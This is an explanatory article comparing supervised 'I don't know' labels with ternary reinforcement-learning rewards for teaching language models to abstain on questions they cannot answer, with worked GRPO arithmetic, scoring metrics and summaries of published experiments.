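# Teaching language models to say "I don't know": supervised labels compared with rewards that penalize wrong answers

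## What are the two ways to train a model to say "I don't know"?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text and picks up many facts in the process. During post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, where the pretrained network might just continue the document. There are always questions it cannot answer, and it tends to respond to these with fluent, specific, wrong answers, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the lead author's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, none in the right season.

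Language models would still make factual errors if their training data were cleaner. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a pretrained model's probabilities fit its training text, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in that text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. A model can still avoid these errors by abstaining. Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the answer, for example by saying "I don't know", and it does not include refusing a harmful request.

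Developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" in two main ways. They can find the questions the model gets wrong, replace the training answers to those questions with "I don't know", and train the model to imitate the new answers. Or they can use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and a wrong answer earns a lower reward than an abstention. Both approaches modify standard training methods that otherwise teach models to guess.

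### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate written answers. Developers collect questions paired with answers, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the written answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. This minimises −Σ log p(y | x), where x is the question and y the written answer. The model doesn't generate any answers itself during training. An ordinary dataset pairs every question with an answer, so SFT on it trains the model to answer whether or not it already knew the fact.

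In reinforcement learning, the model is given a question without the answer. It writes a response, and a scoring program usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0. Even a guess with a 2% chance of success therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", and abstaining ties only when p is zero. Kalai and colleagues generalize this result to any binary grader and compare the model to a student taking an exam that awards nothing for blanks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, has a rubric under which "I don't know" may score below a partly false answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since restated the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy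 incentivizes hallucinations*.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on four sets of factual questions without a search tool. With prompting alone, the model on average answered 32.1% of questions correctly and 53.1% wrongly, and abstained on about 15%. Ordinary SFT reduced abstentions to zero and lowered accuracy to 24.8%. Reinforcement learning with a two-level reward raised accuracy to 36.7%, but it also reduced abstentions to zero, and wrong answers rose to 63.3%.

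Instructions in the prompt do not undo this. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told eleven leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain without penalty. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong, and raising the stated penalty hardly changed either figure.

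### How GRPO turns a reward into behaviour

Most of the reinforcement learning experiments on abstention use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. For each question it goes through these steps:

1. The current model writes a group of responses, 64 of them in the original work.
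2. A scorer gives each response a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory but makes the training signal depend on how a response compares with the others in its group. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that practitioners often sample far more responses per question than they would with older methods.

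A binary reward encourages guessing because it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a group of four responses contains one correct answer, two wrong answers and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each, so training discourages the abstention as much as each error. If no response in the group is correct, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. An abstention therefore never gets a positive advantage, and abstentions become rarer over many rounds. Giving abstention a reward between those for correct and wrong answers gives it a higher advantage than a wrong answer in the same group.

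GRPO's objective also subtracts a penalty, β · KL(trained model ‖ reference model). The reference is a frozen copy of the model, usually from when reinforcement learning began, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from that copy's. The coefficient β sets the penalty's strength; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, which guards against strange behaviour that happens to score well. If the model almost never abstains at the start, the penalty also discourages it from learning to abstain often.

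### The argument that the two methods should differ

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk at Berkeley that training a model to imitate human-written answers can teach it to make things up. In his example, reported by the news site The Decoder, a training set contains a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". If the model has already learned that fact, imitating the answer teaches it to state what it has learned, but otherwise the same example teaches it to produce a film title anyway. The person writing the answer can't tell which is happening because they can't see what the model has learned.

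Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, makes this argument for questions where the user wants a true answer from the model's own memory, not for summaries of a supplied text or for fiction. When the model lacks the fact, he reasons, supervised training either makes it memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or teaches it to invent answers in general. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts. Invented answers are mostly wrong, so they score badly over time, and the model should learn to answer from facts it has stored or abstain.

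The opposite mismatch is also possible. A 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already pointed out that a model imitating someone less knowledgeable will act as though it knows less than it does. Goldberg applies this to small models trained on ChatGPT's output, which may copy ChatGPT's "I don't know" even when they know the answer.

Schulman and Goldberg both thought reinforcement learning would not be enough on its own. According to The Decoder, Schulman wanted imitation to teach the model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when. Goldberg noted that a model can't be rewarded for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so he suggested starting with some supervised examples. He worried that either method might make the model abstain far too often. He proposed a reward with three levels, but warned that it "is not easy to get right".

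Every model has a knowledge boundary between the questions it can answer reliably and those it can't. If the argument is right, labels written from outside the model will misplace that boundary, while a reward based on the model's own attempts will place it more accurately, so the model will give up fewer correct answers. The premise that labelers can't tell what the model knows is weaker than it looked in 2023, because developers can sample a model many times on a question and see whether it ever gets it right. But labels made this way are still one-time estimates, and the model keeps changing after developers make them.

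Early evidence supports part of this account. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S answered them, then fine-tuned the model on different categories. After long training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of test questions of the kind it had reliably answered before, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on well-known facts. Most of the drop came late in training. When they stopped training early, the model trained on unknown facts still scored 95.6%.

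Schulman's explanation for such damage, that the model gets practice at answering without knowledge, has held up less well. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models invented facts about which country a place belongs to. Some places had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model knew none of them, so under Schulman's explanation both kinds should have done about equal harm. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had plausible names, and by 0 to 4 points when they had identifiers. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly overwrite similar old ones. Their finding concerns forgetting, so it leaves open how imitation affects a model's responses to questions it could never answer. The case for abstention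 training rests on those questions.

Another objection, from a reader commenting under Goldberg's essay, is that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the supervised model hallucinated less than the versions trained further by reinforcement learning. A second reader replied that this held only for the largest model. Either way, the reward in that work came from human rankings of answers, which record preferences and set no fixed penalty for a false answer. The hypothesis depends at least as much on what is rewarded as on the use of reinforcement learning.

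### How to score a model that may abstain

Once a model may decline, every response is correct, wrong or an abstention. Several measures follow from the three counts:

- accuracy: correct answers as a share of all questions, with abstentions counted as not correct
- coverage: the share of all questions that the model answers, rightly or wrongly
- conditional accuracy: correct answers as a share of the questions answered
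- error rate: wrong answers as a share of all questions
- truthfulness score: accuracy minus error rate

The last is the default in Wei and colleagues, whose general formula also lets the user choose a weight for each outcome.

Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 50 right. Model B answers 60, gets 45 right and abstains on 40. Model A has higher accuracy, but it makes 50 errors to model B's 15. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* reports the same pattern in two real models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table shows both pairs; coverage, conditional accuracy and truthfulness for the OpenAI models are calculated from the published counts.

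| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| B (invented) | 45% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 75% | +30 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 24% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 46% | −4 |

The accuracy column reflects how willing each model is to answer as well as how much it knows, so it does not rank the models by knowledge. Suppose models A and B hold the same facts and give the same answers whenever both answer. Then on the 40 questions that B skips, A gets 5 right and 35 wrong. B's accuracy is lower because it answers less often. By skipping those questions, B avoids 35 errors but makes 5 unnecessary abstentions, meaning abstentions on questions it could have answered correctly. Finding out whether one model knows more than another requires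 comparing them at the same coverage.

Conditional accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction, because a model can raise it by answering only easy questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with increasingly large penalties for wrong answers. As the penalty grew, conditional accuracy rose from 88.6% to 95.8%, but abstentions rose from almost none to 34.4%, so the share of all problems solved fell from about 89% to about 63%.

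The truthfulness score counts both errors and lost answers, but it reflects a judgement that one wrong answer should cancel one right one. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. On hard questions, this can reward a model for not answering. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question on SimpleQA would score 0, higher than either of the OpenAI models.

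## How are "I don't know" labels made, and what do they teach?

Developers make abstention labels by substituting "I don't know" for the answers to questions the model fails. Fine-tuning on these labels teaches the model to abstain, mostly on questions it knows little about, but also on some it used to get right. How many correct answers it loses depends partly on how developers decide that a question is unknown.

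### From a question to a label

Developers start with questions whose answers they already have, then go through five steps:

1. They ask the model each question, once or several times.
2. They compare each response with the reference answer and mark it right or wrong.
3. They apply a rule that sorts questions into known and unknown, such as "unknown if every attempt was wrong".
4. They replace the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know".
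5. They fine-tune the model on the edited set.

Step 5 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) except for the target answers. The labels suit only the model they were made for, since a question that a 7-billion-parameter model can't answer may be easy for a larger one.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used the simplest rule, a single attempt per question. Its main version keeps the reference answer, adds a question asking whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" depending on whether the attempt was correct. Only a variant in the appendix, R-Tuning-R, replaces the answer with a phrase such as "It is impossible to know". Later papers that use R-Tuning as a baseline often mean a version that replaces answers, as Wei and colleagues do.

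Another variant, R-Tuning-U, sorts questions without checking whether the model was right. The developers sample ten answers to each question and compute their entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the ten that gave a particular answer. Entropy is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the label "I am unsure", regardless of how much the model knows overall. A model that repeats one wrong answer ten times counts as sure. Still, in eight of twelve comparisons, models trained this way were better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones than models trained with the one-attempt version.

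In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten responses from Meta's Llama 2 Chat to each of 8,000 trivia questions. Their basic method labeled a question unknown only if none of the ten responses was correct, which happened for about a quarter of the questions. For known questions, they used one of the model's own correct responses as the training answer. Two variants kept more information from the ten attempts. One put a statement of confidence, such as "I'm about 90% confident", before each known answer. The other made each attempt a separate training example and replaced only the wrong answers with "I don't know". A question the model got right seven times out of ten therefore appeared seven times with an answer and three times with "I don't know".

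Wei and colleagues went much further, sampling 256 responses per question and replacing the answer only if none was correct.

### The threshold hidden in the rule

Each of these rules sets how unreliable an answer can be before developers replace it with "I don't know", though it may look like only a test of whether the model knows something. Suppose the model has probability p of being right on each independent attempt. If developers call a question unknown when all k attempts fail, the probability of an "I don't know" label is (1 − p)^k.

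| Chance of being right per attempt | Labelled unknown: 1 attempt | Labelled unknown: all 10 fail | Labelled unknown: all 256 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.35 | almost 0 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

A question the model gets right 10% of the time will usually become an "I don't know" example under the one-attempt rule, about one time in three under the ten-attempt rule, and practically never under the 256-attempt rule. The two labels are equally likely when the model gets a question right 50% of the time under the one-attempt rule, 6.7% under the ten-attempt rule, and 0.27% under the 256-attempt rule. At 6.7%, the model gives about 14 wrong answers for each right one, and at 0.27% it gives about 370. Developers who use these rules are teaching the model to answer at those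 odds, even if they don't intend to.

If one wrong answer cancels one right one, using a single attempt gives the most sensible threshold of the three methods, but the labels are noisy. On questions the model gets right 80% of the time, this method replaces a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". Developers could reduce this noise by sampling more attempts and using the share that are correct, for instance by labeling a question unknown when fewer than half are. Labeling a question unknown only when every attempt fails also reduces the noise for reliable answers, but it moves the threshold close to zero.

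Labels are less reliable for multiple-choice questions because the model can guess the right answer. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so a single attempt marks as known a quarter of the questions it knows nothing about. If a question is labeled "I don't know" only when ten attempts all fail, and the model guesses afresh each time, only about 6% of the questions it knows nothing about get that label.

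The sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words, also matters because raising it changes p for every question. Wei and colleagues used 0.6 and others have used 1.0, so two groups that use the same number of attempts may still be applying different rules.

### What the labels achieve

Yang and colleagues measured how often the model abstains on questions it can't answer, and how often it abstains unnecessarily, on questions the original model got right. The table gives their results for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on the TriviaQA question set.

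| Version | Abstains when it can't answer | Unnecessary abstention | Response contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Original, with a prompt that permits abstaining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| "I don't know" if all ten attempts fail | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten attempts as separate examples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

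The last column is slightly higher than accuracy because it also counts responses that hedge with "I'm not able to" and then give the right answer. Even the basic labels do better than prompting in every column. Training on all ten attempts produces the most appropriate abstentions but also the most unnecessary ones, as expected, because it adds an "I don't know" example for every failed attempt.

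The effect carries over to some new material. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, chosen so that the model could not know the answers, the version trained on all ten attempts abstained 86% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on the basic labels. On other requests, such as summarising and creative writing, GPT-4 rated the confidence-in-words version (8.61 out of 10) and the ten-attempt version (8.56) almost as highly as the original model (8.62).

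Abstention labels also protect knowledge the model already has. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a comparison model on the same questions but kept the reference answers for the unknown ones. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly, the comparison model scored 87.7%, while the model trained with basic abstention labels scored 95.9%. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' earlier finding that training on unknown facts can damage a model's existing knowledge.

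Zhang and colleagues report even higher abstention rates on questions with no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the Leogoteo. R-Tuning-R abstained on at least 97% of these, while the original models abstained on between 2% and 28%, though the prompt told them they could abstain. But a model that abstains on nearly everything would also do well on this test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version answered 9.6% of questions and got 46.4% of those right, or 4.4% of all questions. An ordinary fine-tuned model answered every question and got 33.3% right. Most of the correct answers lost were probably lucky guesses, since the original model scored 26.8%, barely above chance.

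The 13-billion-parameter version is a fairer test. On ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts such as a person's citizenship, it answered 44% of the questions and got 87.1% of those right, so its accuracy over all questions was 38.3%. The ordinary fine-tuned model reached 66.5%, partly because it had learned from the answers that R-Tuning-R discarded. The original model reached 41.5%. Compared with the original model, training on the labels removed most of the errors here and lost few correct answers.

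### Why abstention spreads

If a model cannot tell ten training questions apart, it must give the same response probabilities for all of them. If three have "I don't know" as their training answer and the other seven have seven different correct answers, SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and each of the seven answers 0.1. A model that then writes its most likely response abstains on all ten questions.

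"I don't know" becomes the most likely response because every abstention label has the same text, while correct answers differ from question to question. Two such labels among the ten would be enough. Real models can tell most questions apart, and they give firmly stored facts a high probability before this training begins, so the risk of wrongly abstaining is greatest for questions near the knowledge boundary.

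A very strict label rule does not prevent a model from abstaining on questions it could have answered. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, using "I don't know" labels only for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. Without a search tool, the fine-tuned model abstained on about 79% of test questions, and its accuracy was 9.8%, down from 22.7% with prompting alone.

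Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a general account of what happens. They propose that when pretraining has given the model nothing useful to go on, fine-tuning teaches it one "blind guess" that does as well as possible across all the unfamiliar training questions. Formally, this guess is the distribution

P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ),

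where the sum covers the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the training signal for example i and L is the loss. In SFT, P_unf is simply the mix of training answers on those examples, which in the ten-question illustration means 0.3 for "I don't know" and 0.1 for each answer. The model falls back on this guess when it meets an unfamiliar question later.

Experiments on Llama 2 7B changed only the answers to unfamiliar training questions. In one multiple-choice experiment, half of those answers were B and half were C, while answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's predictions came to an even split between B and C.

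On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues scored each question's unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong, then compared three training sets:

- With correct answers throughout, the model made more errors as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions, it abstained more as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, its rate of abstention did not depend on familiarity.

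The random-label result is the most informative of the three because both labelled sets contained equally many abstentions, so the placement of the labels must have taught the model when to abstain. This weakens the objection that imitation can only teach a model to say "I don't know" where someone else lacks the answer. If the labels mark questions the model itself gets wrong, SFT can teach it roughly what it does and doesn't know. But the model might still abstain when a familiar fact is phrased in an unfamiliar way.

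Models trained with reinforcement learning also learn to fall back on one safe response, although the ten-question problem is specific to imitation. When Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions if abstaining scored 0, and increasingly guessed if abstaining also scored −3.

Training a model to decline some kinds of questions can also make it decline others. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions that were ambiguous about time or about events after its training cutoff. After training on 2,000 such examples, the model also declined about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar questions that the model should answer, about dated events before the cutoff, prevented this increase. Because the added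 questions closely resemble the declined ones, the model has to learn what separates them.

### Opposite labels for similar questions, and labels that go out of date

Training a model on "I don't know" labels can make it give far fewer correct answers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, built a set of these labels for a particular model. Fine-tuning on labels of this kind lowered accuracy from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

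Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, cite these figures and attribute them to two kinds of conflict in the labels. One, which they call static conflict, is the ten-question problem in practice, where questions that the model represents almost identically get opposite labels. To measure it, they took the model's internal representation of each "I don't know" question and searched for the most similar question that had kept its answer. Many had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction.

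Zhu and colleagues trace this to an abrupt relationship between a question's representation and whether the model gets it right. A simpler explanation is that correctness labels can differ between questions on which the model is equally unsure. Suppose two multiple-choice questions put the model in almost the same internal state, so that it gives option A a probability of 40% on both. If A is right for only one of them, a test of correctness may label them differently. A measure of certainty, such as the entropy of the four probabilities, would treat them alike.

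Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during fine-tuning while its labels stay fixed. A question it failed at the start may become answerable halfway through, but the training answer is still "I don't know". To look for this, Zhu and colleagues used what they call rehearsal training, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on about 1,000 questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then testing it again on everything else. The model improved on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had initially given the right option a probability below 50%.

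That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Any rise in the right option's probability counted as an improvement, even from 20% to 21%, which would not make the "I don't know" label wrong. On TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, only 12% of the questions it was initially weak on improved after a similar amount of rehearsal, and 23% after rehearsal on 8,000 questions. Only a minority of labels on open factual questions seem to go out of date.

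The proposed fix, called CRaFT, deals with both conflicts by throwing data away:

1. Measure how often the model is right on each question and how certain it is.
2. Run rehearsal training and measure again.
3. Drop weak questions on which the model improved.
4. Of the remaining weak questions, label the least certain "I don't know". Of the strong ones, keep the answers to the most certain.
5. Fine-tune the original model on this reduced set.

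The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Both labelled versions had four "I don't know" examples for every answered one, which by itself pushes a model towards abstaining.

| Version | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 66.8% | 33.2% |
| Labels based on correctness alone | 63.9% | 21.6% | 45.4% | 13.2% |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 43.5% | 10.9% |

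CRaFT was meant to reduce unnecessary abstention, but on MMLU it raised the total abstention rate from 14.5% to 37.1%. It gave fewer correct answers than the simpler labels in seven of eight combinations of model and test set. Zhu and colleagues still count it as a clear improvement because their score takes the rate of correct answers and subtracts the error rate multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers. For Llama 3 on MMLU, each error therefore offsets about two correct answers, and the score rises from 20.4 to 34.0.

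The difference nearly disappears on the truthfulness score, which is accuracy minus error rate. The simpler labels score 42.3 on MMLU and CRaFT scores 43.7. On TriviaQA they score 32.2 and 32.6, while the original model, which never abstains, scores 33.6. The diagnosis of conflicting labels may well be right, but these results do not establish that CRaFT fixes over-cautious abstention, because they do not compare the two methods at equal coverage.

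Studies disagree about whether abstention transfers to new kinds of question. In the same experiments, models trained on five tasks at once also ranked their answers better on a sixth, so Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill". *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which proposes a reinforcement learning alternative, reports that supervised honesty training often generalizes poorly.

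Zhu and colleagues report an example of each. Llama 3 trained on the simpler MMLU labels kept almost all its correct answers on a separate science exam and made somewhat fewer errors. But when they trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, correct answers fell from 40.3% to 17.2% and wrong ones from 59.7% to 25.6%. The model had learned to abstain more often, but on this set correct and wrong answers both fell by 57%, so conditional accuracy stayed at 40%.

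### What happens when the model has documents to read

Many systems search for relevant documents and put them in the prompt, a method called retrieval. The documents change which questions the model can answer, but labels made without them reflect only what it remembers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested how well abstention training works with retrieval.

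They compared three versions of Qwen2.5 7B: the original, one trained using R-Tuning with replaced answers and no documents, and one trained using in-context fine-tuning, which includes documents in the training prompts. All of those documents were irrelevant, and the training answer was the correct one if the model knew it from memory and "I don't know" otherwise. The table shows unnecessary abstention as a share of the questions the original model could answer from memory. It also shows accuracy, which was calculated from the published rates.

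| Documents in the prompt | Unnecessary abstention: original | R-Tuning | In-context | Accuracy: original | R-Tuning | In-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.5% | 3.9% | 40% | 32% | 40% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 67.8% | 27.0% | 11% | 8% | 33% |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 0% | 6.6% | 17.1% | 86% | 79% | 64% |

Given irrelevant documents, the original model abstained on over a third of the questions it could answer, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. In-context fine-tuning reduced the share and tripled accuracy, apparently because it trained the model to ignore useless text. But the training data included no useful documents, and when one was present, the model often ignored it too and abstained. Its accuracy with useful documents was 22 percentage points below the original model's.

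Zhou and colleagues also trained versions on helpful documents, or on a mix of helpful and irrelevant ones, always with the correct answer as the target. When given ten irrelevant documents, these versions reached 40% to 43% accuracy, but they never abstained, so the rest of their answers were wrong. Anyone making abstention labels should test the model under the conditions people will use it in, including both good and bad search results.

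### Adjusting abstention after training

With most abstention labels, developers must choose a threshold before training and make new labels if the model turns out too cautious. Jain and colleagues' method lets developers make part of that choice after training. Every training response starts with a marker showing whether it declines or answers. When the trained model receives a question, the software inserts the declining marker if its probability exceeds a chosen cutoff, and the model then usually writes a matching response. Lowering the cutoff makes the model decline more often, with no retraining. The main version of R-Tuning similarly lets developers set a cutoff using the probability of "I am sure".

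Jain and colleagues tried this on a broad set of requests, including harmful requests, unanswerable ones, and questions the model lacked the knowledge to answer. With ordinary sampling, the model declined 90.4% of requests beyond its abilities and 13.3% of similar requests it should have answered. A cutoff of 0.1 raised these rates to 94.8% and 22.8%. With ordinary sampling, adding the markers to training data that already included answerable look-alikes reduced wrongly declined requests from 18.2% to 13.3%.

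Developers can set a cutoff on the model's probability of declining to choose how many correct answers to give up for fewer errors, but a cutoff can't correct how the model ranks questions by that probability. If conflicting labels have taught the model to give an answerable question and an unanswerable one the same probability, it will answer both or decline both at any cutoff.

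## What does a reward that ranks wrong answers below abstention teach?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without abstention labels if it uses a ternary reward, which is highest for a correct answer, lower for an abstention and lowest for a wrong answer. The gaps between the three levels determine how sure the model should be before it answers. Small models trained this way make far fewer errors. With moderate penalties for wrong answers, they lose few correct answers on mathematics but many on medical questions, and a very high penalty can make them abstain on everything.

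### The answering threshold

The ternary reward has two common forms. One gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is an adjustable error penalty. The other gives +1, a and −1 for the same outcomes, where a is an adjustable reward for abstaining.

Let p be the probability that the model is right if it answers. With rewards of +1, 0 and −λ, answering earns on average

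p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer earns −λ and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is the answering threshold. If a wrong answer instead earns −1 and abstaining earns a, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so the threshold is (1 + a)/2.

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Value of a with the same threshold | Right answers that offset one wrong answer |
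|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 81.8% | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0.82 | 10 |

Abstention labels also imply a penalty, though a developer using the reward has to choose λ explicitly. The ten-attempt rule's dividing line of 6.7% corresponds to a λ of about 0.07.

Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which give the same 50% threshold as +1, 0 and −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the abstention reward, a, from −0.95 to 0.3, which gives thresholds from 2.5% to 65%.

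Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. If an error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, the system should give its best guess only when the probability that it is right exceeds 1 − c. With rewards of +1, 0 and −λ, abstaining loses 1 point compared with a correct answer and an error loses 1 + λ. Dividing by the loss for an error gives c = 1/(1 + λ), so Chow's rule gives the same threshold, λ/(1 + λ). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that following the rule doesn't require knowing the exact probability. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80% and the system should answer at both 88% and 96%, so a model only has to learn which side of the threshold a question falls on.

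In *Learning When Not to Answer*, Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019) added a "no answer" option to an early question-answering system that found answers by following links through a database of facts. They argued that the system would always choose "no answer" if it were rewarded as highly as a correct answer, so they set the rewards at +10 for a correct answer, 0 for "no answer" and −0.1 for an error. On a public dataset, the system then declined about 42% of questions. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 24.75% to 40.11%, while accuracy over all questions fell by only 1.3 percentage points.

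Their other settings show that training doesn't always produce the behaviour the threshold predicts. When the reward for a correct answer was cut to 1.25, the threshold was about 7%, but the system answered only around a fifth of the questions and got half of those right. Judging by the ordinary system's accuracy, it could have got roughly 18% of the remaining questions right, so it should have answered many more.

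### One group of responses, worked by hand

GRPO compares each response's reward with its group's average. Suppose a model writes eight responses to each question, with λ set to 1. The table shows each response's reward minus the group average for a hard question and an easier one. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Eight responses | Reward | Group average | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
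|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | Ternary | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 abstaining | Binary | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | Ternary | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 correct, 1 wrong, 2 abstaining | Binary | +0.625 | +0.375 | −0.625 | −0.625 |

Training with the ternary reward makes abstention more likely on the hard question and less likely on the easier one. The binary reward discourages abstentions and errors equally on both questions.

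In any group, the reward for abstaining exceeds the average reward by (λ × wrong − correct)/(group size). This difference is positive exactly when the model's own success rate on the answers it attempts is below the answering threshold, λ/(1 + λ). *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the 50% threshold for λ = 1 from the same counts. With λ = 10, the easier question would also push the model towards abstaining, because five right out of six is 83%, below the threshold of 91%.

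The success rate is measured on responses the model has just written. If the model fails a question early in training and later learns to answer it, the reward switches from favoring abstention to favoring an answer without anyone changing a label. The estimate from one group of responses is still noisy. A model that is right 60% of the time will get two or fewer right out of six attempts about 18% of the time, and training on that group will make it more likely to abstain when it should answer. But the model writes new responses whenever the question comes up again, so such mistakes can average out.

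Wei and colleagues, whose +1, 0, −1 reward cut errors sharply, tracked this effect during training. The share of abstentions rose in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one correct answer. By the arithmetic above, some of the groups with a correct answer, such as the one with two correct and four wrong, would still make abstention more likely, so the fall is an average over groups with opposite effects.

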